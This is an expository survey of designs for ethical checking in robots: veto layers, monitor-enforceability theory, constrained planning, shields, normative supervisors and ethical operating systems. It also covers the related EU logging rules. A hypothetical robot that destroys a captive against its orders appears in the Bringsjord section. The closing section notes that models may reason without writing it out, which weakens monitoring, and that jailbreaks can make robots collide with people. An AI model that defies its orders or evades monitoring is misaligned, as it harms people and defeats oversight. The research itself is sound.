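| AI Act, uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment | Automatic event logs, kept for at least six months | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, regulated products other than machinery | The same, for products that remain directly covered | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |
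| Machinery Regulation, original duties | Interventions and software versions; safety-related decisions of some autonomous machines | Apply from 20 January 2027 |
| Machinery Regulation, added AI duties | Requirements reflecting the AI Act's rules on logs | Due to apply by 2 August 2028 |

So none of the compulsory logging duties in the table applies yet, and none of these rules requires a separate ethical module. An ethical layer could help with the duty to record safety-related decisions, but only if it performs a safety function. A layer that protected only privacy or dignity would probably fall outside that duty.

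### Access, privacy and blame

A log is of little use to outside investigators if only the manufacturer can read it. In 2019, Bremner and colleagues observed that companies making partly autonomous vehicles had so far let only their own experts see the recorded data. They argued that the benefits of opening the data to outsiders outweigh fears about liability. But under the Machinery Regulation, logs serve only to show a national authority, on a reasoned request, that a machine complies with the rules, so the logging duty gives an injured person no right to see them.

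Outsiders may also need the manufacturer's help to understand the data. The draft standard lets each manufacturer or operator decide what its numerical decision codes mean, so outsiders can't interpret an entry such as "0020" without a list of those meanings. A separate ethical layer partly solves this problem because a company could hand over the layer's rules, options and scores without revealing how its task planner works, which may be a more valuable trade secret.

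Giving investigators access to a robot's logs can conflict with people's privacy. The draft standard has optional fields for camera images, sound clips and what the user and robot say to each other. In a home, these could form a detailed record of someone's private life. The exoskeleton study shows a similar problem in the workplace, where investigators used a log meant for robot accidents to judge whether an employee had pushed a colleague.

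An ethical layer's log can be less intrusive than a video, since it can store "resident 2.0 metres away" without storing the resident's face. But investigators may need the image to check that distance. As a compromise, the robot could delete images after a few minutes unless it detects a collision or someone reports an incident. This would protect privacy during ordinary use, but it could lose evidence of harms that nobody notices at the time.

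A separate module also gives a manufacturer something to blame. A company might say that the ethical layer made the decision, even though people wrote its rules and chose its thresholds. A good log makes this harder by recording who set each rule and threshold. The draft standard requires a contact for a responsible person, which is a start, but that person may have had no part in choosing the rules.

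Naming individuals can shift blame unfairly too. In the corridor accident, the manufacturer could use the log to blame the site manager for reducing the safe gap. The Machinery Regulation restricts this defence because it requires manufacturers to set the limits of safety functions in their risk assessments and to rule out operator changes that could create a hazard. The investigator should also ask the manufacturer why a site manager could reduce the gap to 0.5 metres.

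## What can a check on proposed actions not do?

A layer that can only veto actions depends on the task planner for its options, and it can reject a harmful action only if it predicts far enough ahead to detect the harm. People who want ethics inside planning argue from these two limits.

### When every proposal is bad

In the NAO's "save human" run, both of the controller's tasks would have left the stand-in for the human too close to danger. A layer that could only veto would have rejected both, and the stand-in would have walked on to the dangerous object. The robot prevented this because its ethical layer added other tasks.

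Bremner and colleagues see the same weakness in early designs, such as the ethical governor that the roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed for armed robots. A veto can enforce the ban on injury in Asimov's first law but not the ban on harmful inaction, because rejecting a proposed action can't make the robot act.

### What halting can enforce

A theorem from computer security explains how general this problem is. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, published in 2000, considered any mechanism that watches a program's steps as they happen and halts the program before a step that would break a policy. Such a monitor does not know what the program will do later or what it might have done instead. Schneider proved that it can enforce a policy only if three conditions hold:

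- Each run of the program obeys or breaks the policy by itself, whatever happens in other runs.
- Once a run has broken the policy, nothing that follows can repair it.
- A run that breaks the policy does so after a finite number of steps.

Computer scientists call such a policy a safety property. The term is narrower than safety in everyday speech, and means that some specified bad thing never happens. If P(σ) means that run σ obeys the policy, the definition is

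¬P(σ) ⇒ ∃σ′ ≼ σ : ∀τ ≽ σ′ : ¬P(τ)

If a run σ breaks the policy, it has a finite opening part σ′ such that every run τ that begins with σ′ also breaks the policy.

A liveness property requires instead that something good eventually happens. However long it has failed to happen, it may still happen at the next step, so a monitor can never detect a violation. In Schneider's example, a monitor can stop a seller who has taken a payment from doing anything except providing the service, but it cannot make the seller provide it, because the seller can stop acting. Likewise, if a robot is driving away from someone in danger, halting it leaves the person in danger. Rushby had reached a similar conclusion about kernels in 1989, but by an informal argument.

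Adding a deadline to the duty does not solve the problem. "Reach the person within ten seconds" is formally a safety property, because there is a definite moment at which the robot has broken it. But Schneider points out that some safety properties are also unenforceable. Halting a program cannot enforce a limit on how many seconds anyone waits for a resource, because the clock keeps running. It can enforce a limit counted in the program's own steps. A robot's ethical layer cannot stop the clock or the person walking towards the hob.

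Monitors with more powers can do more. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, distinguish four kinds:

- A truncation automaton can only halt the program.
- A suppression automaton can also drop single actions and let the program continue.
- An insertion automaton can halt the program or add actions.
- An edit automaton can both drop and add actions.

An ethical layer that rejects one task and waits for another is a suppression automaton. The NAO robot's layer, which adds tasks, is closer to an edit automaton.

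Ligatti and colleagues also define useful enforcement by two requirements. The monitor's output must always obey the policy, and the monitor must not change the meaning of a run that already obeyed it. Without the second requirement, a monitor could enforce almost any policy by ignoring the program and producing the same harmless output every time. For example, it could enforce every ban on movement by never letting the robot move.

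Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, proved that program monitors called edit automata can enforce every computable safety property that permits a program to do nothing, and also some liveness properties. The monitor withholds actions while the program runs as if they had taken effect, then releases them once the whole sequence obeys the policy. For instance, it can enforce "a program that does anything must eventually perform an audit" by withholding every action until the audit.

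A robot can rarely use this method. Ligatti and colleagues acknowledge that a monitor cannot pretend to send an email, wait for the reply and then decide whether to send it. A robot likewise cannot pretend to walk up to someone to see how the person reacts. Inserting actions is more useful to a robot, but the layer needs to know what to insert. Ligatti and colleagues mention monitors that cannot insert an action because they lack a secret key. A robot's layer is more likely to lack a plan, such as where to stand and how to get there in time.

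The table applies these results to some possible duties of a care robot.

| Duty | Kind of policy | Layer that only vetoes | Layer that can also insert actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never enter an occupied bathroom | Safety | Can enforce it | Can enforce it |
| Eventually call for help after a resident falls | Liveness | Cannot | Can, if it is able to make the call |
| Never leave a person beside a lit hob for over ten seconds | Safety, but depends on a clock | Cannot | Only if it finds a useful action in time |
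| Never let visitors work out from the robot's rounds who is ill | Depends on comparing possible runs | Cannot enforce exactly this | Cannot enforce exactly this |

The last duty fails Schneider's first condition, because what a visitor can infer from one round depends on what the robot would have done if nobody were ill. Either layer could enforce a stricter rule, such as visiting every room in the same order each day, but this would be somewhat worse for the people who need more visits.

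### Permitted steps into a dead end

An ethical layer can also approve a series of individually harmless steps that leads to a situation where every available action causes harm. Dennis and colleagues acknowledged this limitation in their consequence engine.

Suppose a hospital robot is pushing a heavy linen cart to a ward. It can take a narrow passage or a wider but longer corridor. Porters are about to bring an emergency patient's bed through the passage from the far end. The layer scores harm to people as 0 for none, 4 for a collision and 10 for something worse.

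| Position | Option | Harm in the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Junction | Turn into the passage | 0 |
| Junction | Take the corridor | 0 |
| Passage entrance | Drive to the middle | 0 |
| Passage entrance | Back out | 0 |
| Middle, facing the bed | Push on and hit a porter | 4 |
| Middle, facing the bed | Reverse and hit a nurse | 4 |
| Middle, facing the bed | Stop and block the patient's way to treatment | 10 |

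A layer that checks one step ahead permits turning into the passage and then driving to the middle, and the controller chooses both because the passage is shorter. Once the robot is there, every option harms someone. If the layer vetoes all harmful actions, the robot stays where it is, which is the worst of the three options. If the layer picks the least bad action, the robot hits somebody. The main property that Dennis and colleagues proved would still hold, because the engine never picks an action with a worse outcome for humans than the alternatives.

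Looking two steps ahead avoids the trap. Let S(a) be the harm from action a, and S(b | a) the harm from action b when it follows a. The layer then chooses the action that minimises

S(a) + min_b S(b | a)

At the passage entrance, driving to the middle scores 0 + 4 = 4. Backing out scores 0 + 0 = 0, so the robot backs out.

In Dennis and colleagues' grid model, the robot's first move to the far corner led to a dead end of this kind. The engine did not reject the move because the robot could detect that the humans were in danger only after they had taken at least one step.

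A check that simulates one choice at a time cannot compare sequences of choices, however far ahead it simulates. Winfield's e-puck engine simulated ten seconds ahead but tested each destination separately. Comparing sequences of its 30 or so destinations would have meant simulating about 900 two-step or 27,000 three-step sequences every half second.

A veto could in principle avoid dead ends if someone identified in advance the positions from which every continuation causes harm. "Never enter such a position" is itself a safety property, so a monitor could enforce it. Designers of shields, components that block a learning agent's unsafe actions while it runs, try to identify these positions ahead of time. Schneider's theorem does not cover monitors that have information about future steps, and he left open how much more they could enforce.

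### Verdicts on whole plans

Some moral judgements depend on how an action fits into a plan. *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019) gives the example of an action that temporarily makes things worse but is necessary for a much better result. A utilitarian check on that action alone would forbid it, although a check on the whole plan could require it.

Lindner and colleagues also compare two versions of the trolley problem. In the standard version, pulling a lever diverts the trolley from five people to one. In the other, a bystander can save the five only by pushing a large man off a footbridge to stop the trolley with his body. The researchers assign +5 if the five survive and −5 if they die, and +1 or −1 for the one person. In both versions, acting gives a total of 5 − 1 = 4, and doing nothing gives 1 − 5 = −4.

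The totals are the same, but many people judge the two cases differently. One explanation is that the man's death is a side effect of pulling the lever, whereas pushing a man off the footbridge uses his death as the means of saving the five. A program can test this by removing the harm from the plan's effects and running it again. If the diverted trolley leaves the one man alive, the five still survive, so his death was a side effect. If the push does not put the man on the track, the trolley kills the five, so the harm was a means.

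Lindner and colleagues define several principles for judging plans, and these require different amounts of information.

| Principle | What a checker has to examine | Pull the lever | Push the man |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological: no action is wrong in itself | Each action separately | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Utilitarian: reach the best possible final state | Every final state that the agent could reach | Permitted | Permitted |
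| Do no harm | The plan with every combination of its actions left out | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Do no harm as a means | The plan without its harmful effects | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Asimov's first law | Every alternative plan | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Only the deontological principle suits a check on one action at a time, and it works only if someone has already labelled pushing as wrong in itself and pulling the lever as neutral. Asimov's first law forbids both actions and also forbids doing nothing, so a layer that used the law as a veto would reject every plan. The NAO robot avoids this problem by ranking its options instead of rejecting every imperfect one.

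Lindner and colleagues also study how hard these judgements are to compute. The difficulty varies widely with how each principle is defined. For a plan of n actions, the deontological check needs n evaluations. Directly checking "do no harm" means running up to 2ⁿ versions of the plan, which is over a million for 20 actions. For Asimov's law, the checker has to determine whether any other plan would avoid the harm, which is itself a planning problem. In planning languages of this kind, deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete, and every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. A layer that applies this principle to whole plans therefore has to do much of the planning that separation was supposed to keep out of it.

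It is easier to tell the layer the plan's purpose. Suppose a care robot switches off a hall light and frightens a resident who dislikes the dark. The fright is a side effect if the robot's goal is to save electricity, but a means if the goal is to keep the resident in bed. A layer that receives only "switch off the hall light" cannot distinguish these cases, but the planner could also send it the goal, as the NAO's controller already does. A planner that picks one movement at a time has no whole plan to send.

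Judging a plan as a whole can also miss harm. In Lindner and colleagues' model, a plan's value depends on its final state. If a robot hurts someone halfway through and the pain is gone by the end, the harm doesn't affect the plan's value unless the programmer adds a lasting fact to represent it.

### Small acts that add up

Checking each action, or even each plan, can miss a wrong that builds up over weeks. One reminder to drink water helps a resident, but forty a day would be harassment. A layer that checks each reminder separately may approve all forty.

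Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanical Conscience*, make this objection to ethical governors and consequence engines, and propose a running total of violations. Each norm i has a score φᵢ, which is negative when an action breaks the norm and measures how badly. The deviation at step t is

Dₜ = Σᵢ αᵢ · max(0, −φᵢ)

where αᵢ is the weight of the norm. The running total, which they call "mechanical guilt", is

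G_T = Σₜ γᵗ · Dₜ, for t from 0 to T

The discount factor γ is greater than 0 and at most 1. Human overseers can monitor G_T while the system runs.

Suppose a norm requires a robot to stay at least 1 metre from residents. With a weight of 1 and no discounting (γ = 1), passing someone at 0.9 metres adds 0.1 to the violation total. Fifty such passes add up to 5, so an overseer would notice a pattern that a check on single actions might miss if it tolerates small violations. But with γ = 0.9, later violations count for less, and the total can never exceed 1 however many times the robot passes at that distance.

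The measure does not solve the reminder problem, because forty reminders that each satisfy every norm add zero to the running total. Catching them requires a norm that limits their number, such as "no more than ten reminders a day". The eleventh reminder then breaks a rule by itself, and an ordinary veto with a counter could block it. Schneider's monitors can also take past actions into account. One of his examples stops a program from sending messages once it has read a file. A veto can therefore prevent cumulative wrongs that designers foresee, and the running total is little help with the rest.

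Batzorig and colleagues combine the measure with a filter that changes the planner's action as little as possible. It chooses the action u that minimises

‖u − u_base‖² + η · D(u)

where u_base is the planner's proposal, D(u) is the deviation that u would cause and η is the strength of the correction. This is weaker than a veto when η is small. For example, if the speed limit is 1 metre a second, the planner proposes 1.5 and η is 0.4, the filter slows the robot only to 1.3. It enforces the limit fully in this case only if η is at least 1.

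In 200 simulated episodes of four agents crossing a shared space, agents without a filter came too close to each other in 18.7% of time steps. Filtering each agent by its own norms lowered the rate only to 17.9%. Adding a norm about the distance between pairs of agents cut it to 3.1%, but the share of completed tasks fell from 96.4% to 92.2%.

The simulation supports the claim that agents can each follow their own rules and together still create a danger. It is weaker evidence about wrongs that build up over time, because a near-collision is visible in a single moment and the improvement came from adding a missing rule. Batzorig and colleagues describe the evaluation as illustrative and have not yet compared their filter with ethical governors.

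### Letting the layer make proposals

The natural way to address the inaction problem is to have the layer generate options itself, as the NAO's does. Bremner and colleagues did not make the controller propose every possible task, because they wanted to keep the layer independent of the controller and because most settings offer far too many possible actions. Proposing every task had worked for the e-puck because its arena could be divided into a small grid.

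They argue that an ethical layer can search more narrowly than a general planner. Its principles indicate what to look for, and it needs to search only when every task from the controller is unacceptable. Their planner module adds three tasks, partly to keep the robot responsive.

To propose actions as well as check them, the layer needs a second planner. Bremner and colleagues built theirs around one kind of rescue, walking to a point on the person's path, and admit that this "does not generalize well". If a pan were about to catch fire, the robot might need to switch off the hob or shout a warning, and their planner would propose neither. They expect that it usually misses the best solution even in their simple arena.

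They suggest Bayesian optimisation as a more general method. This machine-learning technique uses earlier results to decide which option to try next, but it needs a single score for each option. They had removed such a score from the decision module to make the module easier to verify and explain, so the designers would have to find a score that matches the module's rules.

The proof can still hold with the extra planner. If the predictions are accurate and the ranking always has a clear winner, adding a poor option cannot make the decision module choose something worse, because the new option must still beat all the others. Engineers can therefore leave the option generator unverified and verify only the module that chooses. This still guarantees that the robot picks the best option it has, but not that a rescue will be among the options. More options also make the proof much slower, as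 going from two tasks to three showed.

It is harder to make the layer look further ahead while keeping its decision module small and provable. The NAO's layer still chooses one task at a time, so it could lead the robot into a dead end like the one in the hospital passage. If the decision module compared whole sequences of tasks, it would have hundreds of options, far more than Bremner and colleagues could check. The simulation module could reduce the number by passing on only the best continuation of each task. But it would need the code of ethics to decide which continuation is best, so part of the moral choice would take place in software that nobody has proved correct.

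## Can ethics be built into planning and still be verified?

If engineers can verify a planner with built-in ethical rules, they have less need for a separate ethical layer. Such a planner would also avoid the limits of a veto, because it could search for a rescue and stay out of dead ends.

People often conflate two design choices: whether programmers write the ethical rules separately from the task, and whether a separate component applies those rules while the robot runs. The NAO's ethical layer is separate in both ways, while a robot trained on a single reward that mixes speed with safety has neither kind of separation. A designer can also write the rules separately but have the planner apply them, which keeps the rules open to inspection without a second module.

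### Ethics as a constraint on the plan

Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein (2021) take this third approach in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*. They criticise ethical governors as "myopic" because they evaluate only the next action. They also object to putting ethics into the task's reward, both because a small change to a reward can greatly change behaviour and because developers have to convert harm and progress into the same units.

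Their design has three parts. The task model is a Markov decision process, which lists the possible states, the actions, the probability of each result and the reward for it. The ethical context holds the information that the rules need, such as which states are forbidden. The moral principle, ρ, is a test that a policy passes or fails, where a policy is a complete rule for choosing an action in every state. The planner then solves

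maximise V^π over all policies π, subject to ρ(π)

V^π is the expected total reward of policy π. Because ρ is a constraint and not part of the reward, no gain in speed can make up for failing the test.

Svegliato and colleagues offer simplified versions of three ethical theories. Under divine command theory, the policy must have no chance of entering a forbidden state. Under prima facie duties, the expected total penalty for neglected duties must stay within a tolerance τ. Under virtue ethics, the robot may take an action only if a moral exemplar took it in the same state.

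They call the cost of compliance the "price of morality":

ψ = max over states s of |V_moral(s) − V_amoral(s)|

V_moral is the value of the best policy that passes the test, and V_amoral is the value of the best policy without it.

Take the hospital robot with the linen cart again. Suppose the passage takes 2 minutes but brings a 1 in 10 chance of blocking an emergency bed, and the corridor takes 4 minutes with no such risk. With a penalty of 10 for blocking a bed, the passage has an expected penalty of 1. If the junction is the only place where the robot has a choice, the results are:

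| Tolerance τ | Best permitted policy | Average time | Price of morality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Always take the corridor | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 0.5 | Choose at random, half and half | 3 minutes | 1 minute |
| 1 | Always take the passage | 2 minutes | 0 |

The middle row results from limiting an average, though it may look odd. In the driving simulations of Svegliato and colleagues, the best policy under the highest tolerance also chose at random between normal and high speed on one road. An investigator who asked why the car had sped on a particular day would find only that its speed had been chosen at random.

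The simulated car made three journeys across a city, and a policy's value depended on travel time. Forbidding high speed, as well as normal speed in heavy pedestrian traffic, lowered this value by 21% to 28% compared with the unconstrained policy. The loss fell to between 7% and 19% with the highest tolerance for neglected duties. Following exemplars who avoided highways and crowded places led to a 94% loss on one journey.

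Svegliato and colleagues also asked seven experts in planning and robotics to make the car follow the same speed rules in two ways. When the experts defined duties and penalties, they took an average of 24 minutes, and every resulting policy met the requirements. When they changed the reward instead, they took an average of 45 minutes, and most of the cars either broke the rules too often or drove more slowly than necessary. The study was small, but it supports writing the rules separately. It gives no evidence on whether a planner or a separate layer should apply them, because nobody built a layer for comparison.

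### What the planner's guarantee depends on

If the solver works correctly, its policy satisfies the moral principle in the model. Engineers can also check the policy without trusting the solver. Comparing it with a list of forbidden states takes at most two operations for each combination of state, action and forbidden state. For 10,000 states, 10 actions and 100 forbidden states, that is at most 20 million operations, which a short program could finish in seconds.

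However, the guarantee depends on the model's probabilities. If beds really come through the passage 3 times in 10, the half-and-half policy has an expected penalty of 1.5, three times the limit. Svegliato and colleagues accept that the model's accuracy limits the system's quality. The NAO's simulator could make the same kind of mistake. Engineers could correct the simulator and keep the proof about the decision module, whereas the integrated planner would need a new policy.

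The ban on forbidden states is also so strict that even a one-in-a-billion chance of entering one violates it. A realistic model may therefore leave the robot with no permitted policy. Svegliato and colleagues call such a system "unrealizable" and advise developers to reconsider it. In *Logic-Based Ethical Planning*, Grandi, Lorini and colleagues (2022) avoid a single pass-or-fail test by ranking values written in temporal logic and using them to compare whole plans.

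### Guarantees for learned policies

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (2024), a systematic review, found that many ethical learning agents get their ethics from the reward or objective. Multi-objective reinforcement learning keeps one reward for the task and another for ethics, so designers can see both before combining them.

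Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, in *Guaranteeing the learning of ethical behaviour through MORL* (2021), show how to combine the rewards safely. They call a policy ethical if no other policy earns more ethical reward, and ethical-optimal if it also earns the most task reward among the ethical policies. Their theorem is that, if an ethical policy exists, there is a weight w > 0 such that every policy that maximises

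V_task + w · V_ethics

is ethical-optimal. Suppose that one policy earns 10 for the task but commits a violation scored at −1, while another earns 6 with no violation. The first totals 10 − w and the second totals 6, so any weight above 4 makes the robot prefer the second. Designers pick a weight that interferes with learning as little as possible, according to *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025).

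The theorem is about the best policy, not the policy a robot has learned when training stops. The robot behaves as guaranteed only once its learned policy is close enough to the best one, and the theorem provides no test for that.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024), in *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, check the policy itself. Their example is a drone that carries biohazardous material to a hospital in high winds and should avoid a playground. They write the duty in deontic logic, the logic of obligation:

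⊗[α s-stit: P≥0.75(¬◇playground)]

This means the drone, α, ought to follow a strategy with at least a 75% chance of never flying over the playground. The checker computes the policy with the highest expected reward. It then deletes every action outside that policy from the model and passes the reduced model to Storm, a probabilistic model checker, which tests the formula.

In this logic, an agent's obligations are whatever its reward-maximising policy guarantees. A successful check shows that the reward leads to the required behaviour, not that the requirement is morally right. If the check fails, a second algorithm changes the policy but not the reward. Requiring a 75% chance that the drone avoids the playground reduced its expected reward by about 15%, from 142 to almost 120. Requiring near-certain avoidance reduced it to just under 110. A 75% threshold still allows the drone to cross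 the playground on one delivery in four, and Shea-Blymyer and Abbas say that the threshold should reflect the risk that stakeholders accept.

Their largest test was a model of a cart balancing a pole, with 50,000 states and over three million transitions. Checking an obligation took 20 to 25 seconds in the cases they report, whereas each of the NAO's properties took days to check with three tasks. This is good evidence that verification isn't limited to small ethical modules. But the formulas concerned the angle of the pole and the position of the cart, which have no moral content. The model was also an approximation built from recorded runs. And 50,000 states are few for a robot, since an arm with seven joints and ten positions per joint has ten million.

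### Shields

A shield is applied separately, like an ethical layer, but its designers do much of the looking ahead in advance. From a specification and a simplified model of the surroundings, they compute a set W of safe states. W is the largest set that contains no forbidden state and in which the robot always has an action whose every possible result is also in W. The shield then allows an action a in state s only if

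every possible result of a in s belongs to W

In the hospital, the middle of the passage is outside W when a bed is coming, so the shield would block the step that leads there, provided the model includes the bed.

A robot that trains behind a shield may not learn to behave well without it. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas tested this in 24 random grid worlds, where the agent could earn points from coins it was supposed to avoid. The shield prevented violations during training. But when the agent learned only from the reward, its chance of obeying the rule without the shield fell below 20% on average.

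The researchers also trained the agent to meet the obligation, and they suggest that engineers could then remove the shield to save computation. The average results do not yet support this, because the agent's chance of meeting the obligation rose but levelled out below 70%, short of the required 75%.

### The normative supervisor

Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, argues that temporal logic, the usual language for shields, suits simple safety constraints better than laws and ethical norms, which have exceptions and definitions. For example, a driver must not proceed at a red light but may turn right if it is safe. A program must encode that turning right counts as proceeding, that the permission overrides the ban, and what counts as safe.

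Neufeld and colleagues introduced the normative supervisor, a separate module for such norms, in 2021. At each step it translates facts about the current state and the norms into defeasible deontic logic, in which one rule can defeat another. A theorem prover works out which actions are forbidden, and the supervisor removes them from the agent's choices. If every action is forbidden, a "lesser evil" component scores them by how much of the code they violate. The supervisor works without a model of what will happen next, so, like a governor, it cannot look far ahead.

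In 2022 Neufeld also used the supervisor in training. Each time the agent chose a forbidden action, it received a fixed penalty in a separate ethical reward. The test was a small version of the video game Pac-Man, in which the player can eat a blue ghost for 200 extra points. The norms required Pac-Man to be benevolent, and stated that eating a person is not benevolent and that eating a blue ghost counts as eating a person. The prover derived a ban on eating blue ghosts from these norms, although none of them stated it directly.

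After 9,000 training games, Neufeld tested the agents on 1,000 more:

| Where the norms applied | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 68.5% | 442 | 0.851 |
| In training only | 82.0% | 434 | 0.142 |
| Supervisor during play only | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
| Both | 86.3% | 448 | 0.001 |

Training alone left about one violation every seven games. When Neufeld added the supervisor, it prevented nearly all of these violations, so most were avoidable and the learned policy had not reached the ethical optimum.

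The supervisor alone stopped the violations but made the agent play badly. Neufeld compares this to a car that reaches a road, learns that it is private and has to turn back, when it could have planned another route from the start. The combination did best. Pac-Man ate only one ghost, by accident, when he collided with it just as it became edible.

This result favours using both methods, but the test used only a five-by-three grid with one ghost. It may also make a separate layer look worse than it is, because the agent under the supervisor had trained without norms. An agent that trained with the supervisor switched on might have learned to plan around its restrictions.

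### Conflicting and second-best duties

Neufeld's training method has trouble when norms conflict. If one norm requires an action and a weaker one forbids it, the prover applies the stronger norm, so the agent receives no penalty for breaking the weaker one. This seems right for a parent who speeds to get a dying child to hospital, but wrong if the agent caused the conflict, for instance by making two promises it could not keep. Without a penalty, the agent is not trained to avoid such conflicts. Neufeld leaves open how to tell the two cases apart.

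A harder problem comes from contrary-to-duty obligations, which arise only when an agent breaks another duty. For example, a home robot might be required to stay out of a bedroom, but to announce itself if it does go in. It has three options: stay out, enter and announce itself, or enter silently. Because it can take only one action at a time, the duty to stay out forbids both ways of entering. That strict conclusion defeats the rule about announcing, so both ways of entering receive the same penalty, and a robot that is going to enter anyway doesn't learn to prefer announcing itself. Neufeld suggests graded penalties but does not test them.

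Shea-Blymyer and Abbas can check some second-best duties. In one version of the drone example, the drone's first duty is to move to a checkpoint. If it slips north instead, it should return to the start and try again. They forced the drone north and verified that it then had a duty to return. The breach and the remedy are separate steps here, whereas the bedroom robot has to compare two breaches within one choice. Their method also requires designers to identify the states in which the first duty has been broken.

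### Ethics in the operating system

Selmer Bringsjord and colleagues want to put ethical reasoning deeper in the robot than a planner or an add-on module. In *Toward a general logicist methodology for engineering ethically correct robots* (Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello, 2006), they proposed that robots should perform only actions they can prove permissible. In later work, they considered where that proof should take place.

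Bringsjord, Naveen Sundar and colleagues (2014), in *Akratic robots and the computational logic thereof*, argue from a case of akrasia, or acting against one's own judgement of what one ought to do. In the robot version, which is purely logical, the program contains a belief that it ought to do one thing and a "desire", in effect a stored goal, to do something incompatible. The desire overrides the belief, and the program later derives the conclusion that it should have done its duty.

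The example is Robert, a NAO robot that has been knocked over by enemy machines called sparkbots. As a result, it has the goal of destroying them, but its orders are to detain any it finds. In the first sequence, Robert captures a sparkbot, proves that it ought not to destroy the prisoner, and destroys it anyway. In the second, ethical reasoning connected to the operating system prevents this.

Bringsjord and colleagues trace such behaviour to poor engineering rather than anything like human weakness. Robert began as a rescue robot with a self-defence module, and its handlers later added a module for managing detainees. Each module seemed fine to its developers when they considered it alone.

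Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2015), in *Ethical Regulation of Robots Must Be Embedded in Their Operating Systems*, give a worked example of the same problem. A hospital robot has a new empathy module that obliges it to take care of a patient's needs. Another module reports that the patient needs money. To give money the robot must have some, and the only way it can get any is to sell drugs, which is illegal and therefore forbidden. Checking each module M separately means asking whether

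K ∪ M ⊢ ⊥

that is, whether the robot's general knowledge K and the contents of M lead to a contradiction. Both modules pass. A check on the whole robot adds its ethical rules R and all the modules together:

K ∪ R ∪ M₁ ∪ M₂ ∪ … ⊢ ⊥

An automatic theorem prover found the contradiction.

They therefore propose that every robot operating system should include an "ethical substrate" between the sensors and motors and all higher-level software. It would check every planned action and every new module. They also want it to be hard to remove, because someone who steals a military robot could delete an ethics module that sits on top of the other software.

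The substrate is itself a separate layer, although this argument sounds like a case against one. It has strict versions of two requirements for a reference monitor, completeness and protection from tampering, but it conflicts with the third, that the monitor be small enough to verify. Bringsjord's group uses a very expressive logic based on first-order logic, for which no program can settle every question. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord concede that verification would be hard and that few people have the training for it.

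They had not built the substrate either, because their laboratory had no access to healthcare or military robots at the operating-system level. Their existing system used ethical reasoning only when a situation seemed ethically charged, so it did not meet their requirement. The full check also needs an accurate logical description of every module, which may be hard to get for a neural network. Four years later, *Logicist Machine Ethics Can Save Us* (Bringsjord and Giancola, 2019) still presented ethical operating systems as something robots need.

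### Comparing the designs

| Design | What is proved | Loss of task performance | Changing the rules | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAO's ethical layer | Module follows its priorities for two or three tasks | Not measured | Edit and verify the module again | Log of options, scores and deciding rule |
| Ethically compliant planning | Policy passes the moral test in the model | 7% to 94% in driving simulations | Edit the context and solve again | Readable rules, but the reason for one action may lie many steps ahead |
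| Weighted ethical reward | The best policy is ethical, if any policy is | 2% of average score in Pac-Man | Find a new weight and retrain | Separate rewards, but learned estimates |
| Obligation check | Policy meets a stated probability in the model | About 15% for the drone | Check again and adjust the policy if needed | Readable duty with a yes-or-no result |
| Shield | Robot stays in safe states if the model is right | No comparable figure | Compute the safe states again | Can log blocked actions |
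| Normative supervisor | Whether the norms forbid each action, worked out during use | 94% of average score in Pac-Man alone; none with norm-guided training | Edit the norms | Can log the norms behind each verdict |
| Ethical substrate | Nothing yet for the full design | Not measured | Edit the rules and check all modules again | Would give a logical proof |

The losses come from different tasks and measures, so we can't use them to rank the designs. Of these studies, only Neufeld's applies the same norms inside an agent, outside it, and in both places at once.

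The proofs show that ethics can be built into planning and still be verified when engineers have a finite, accurate model of the robot's task and surroundings. A separate layer has the advantage when they lack such a model or expect to replace the planner often, but someone still has to supply the predictions it evaluates.

Applying rules separately also makes them quicker to change. New norms in the supervisor can take effect at the next step, while a learned policy needs more training. When Neufeld added a norm permitting Pac-Man to eat blue ghosts, the trained agents got exactly the same results as the agent without norms. Quick changes are also a danger, as Vanderelst and Winfield showed with their altered robot.

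For auditors, it matters most that the rules are written separately. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that giving each value its own reward makes trade-offs explicit and could make learning auditable. An auditor could then see how much weight safety had against speed. But the robot still learns from training to estimate how much safety an action will bring, and the auditor cannot trace that estimate to a rule in the way the NAO's log allows.

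Engineers who have the resources for both could write the norms once, plan with them, and use a small separate module to check each action against them before the robot carries it out. The module would catch mistakes in planning or learning, and it would rarely have to interrupt a planner that follows the same norms. It would not catch a mistake in the norms themselves, because the planner and the module would use the same norms.

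## Does a separate layer work when the planner is a learned model?

Many recent robots take instructions in ordinary language. In one common design, a large language model turns the instruction into a list of commands, such as "go to the kitchen", and conventional software carries them out. A vision-language-action model instead converts camera images and an instruction directly into movements. Engineers cannot search every state of either planner, because its behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers and its input can be any sentence a person types.

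Designers could rely on the planner's training instead of a separate layer, but the evidence on how far training carries over to new situations is mixed. In early experiments for OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, researchers gave a language model an extra stage of training on either "aligned" or "misaligned" documents. The choice made little difference to the model's scores on realistic chat and agent tests. Anthropic had more success with training that teaches principles. Training on stories about AI systems behaving admirably, and on documents about the constitution of its model Claude, improved results on tests very unlike the training material. Training on demonstrations of good behaviour was often not enough. Both companies tested language models rather than robots.

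Engineers can also read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but this safeguard may be weakening. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. An attacker may also bypass the training altogether. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) notes that "jailbreaks", prompts that defeat a model's safeguards, can make even commercial robots collide with people or block emergency exits.

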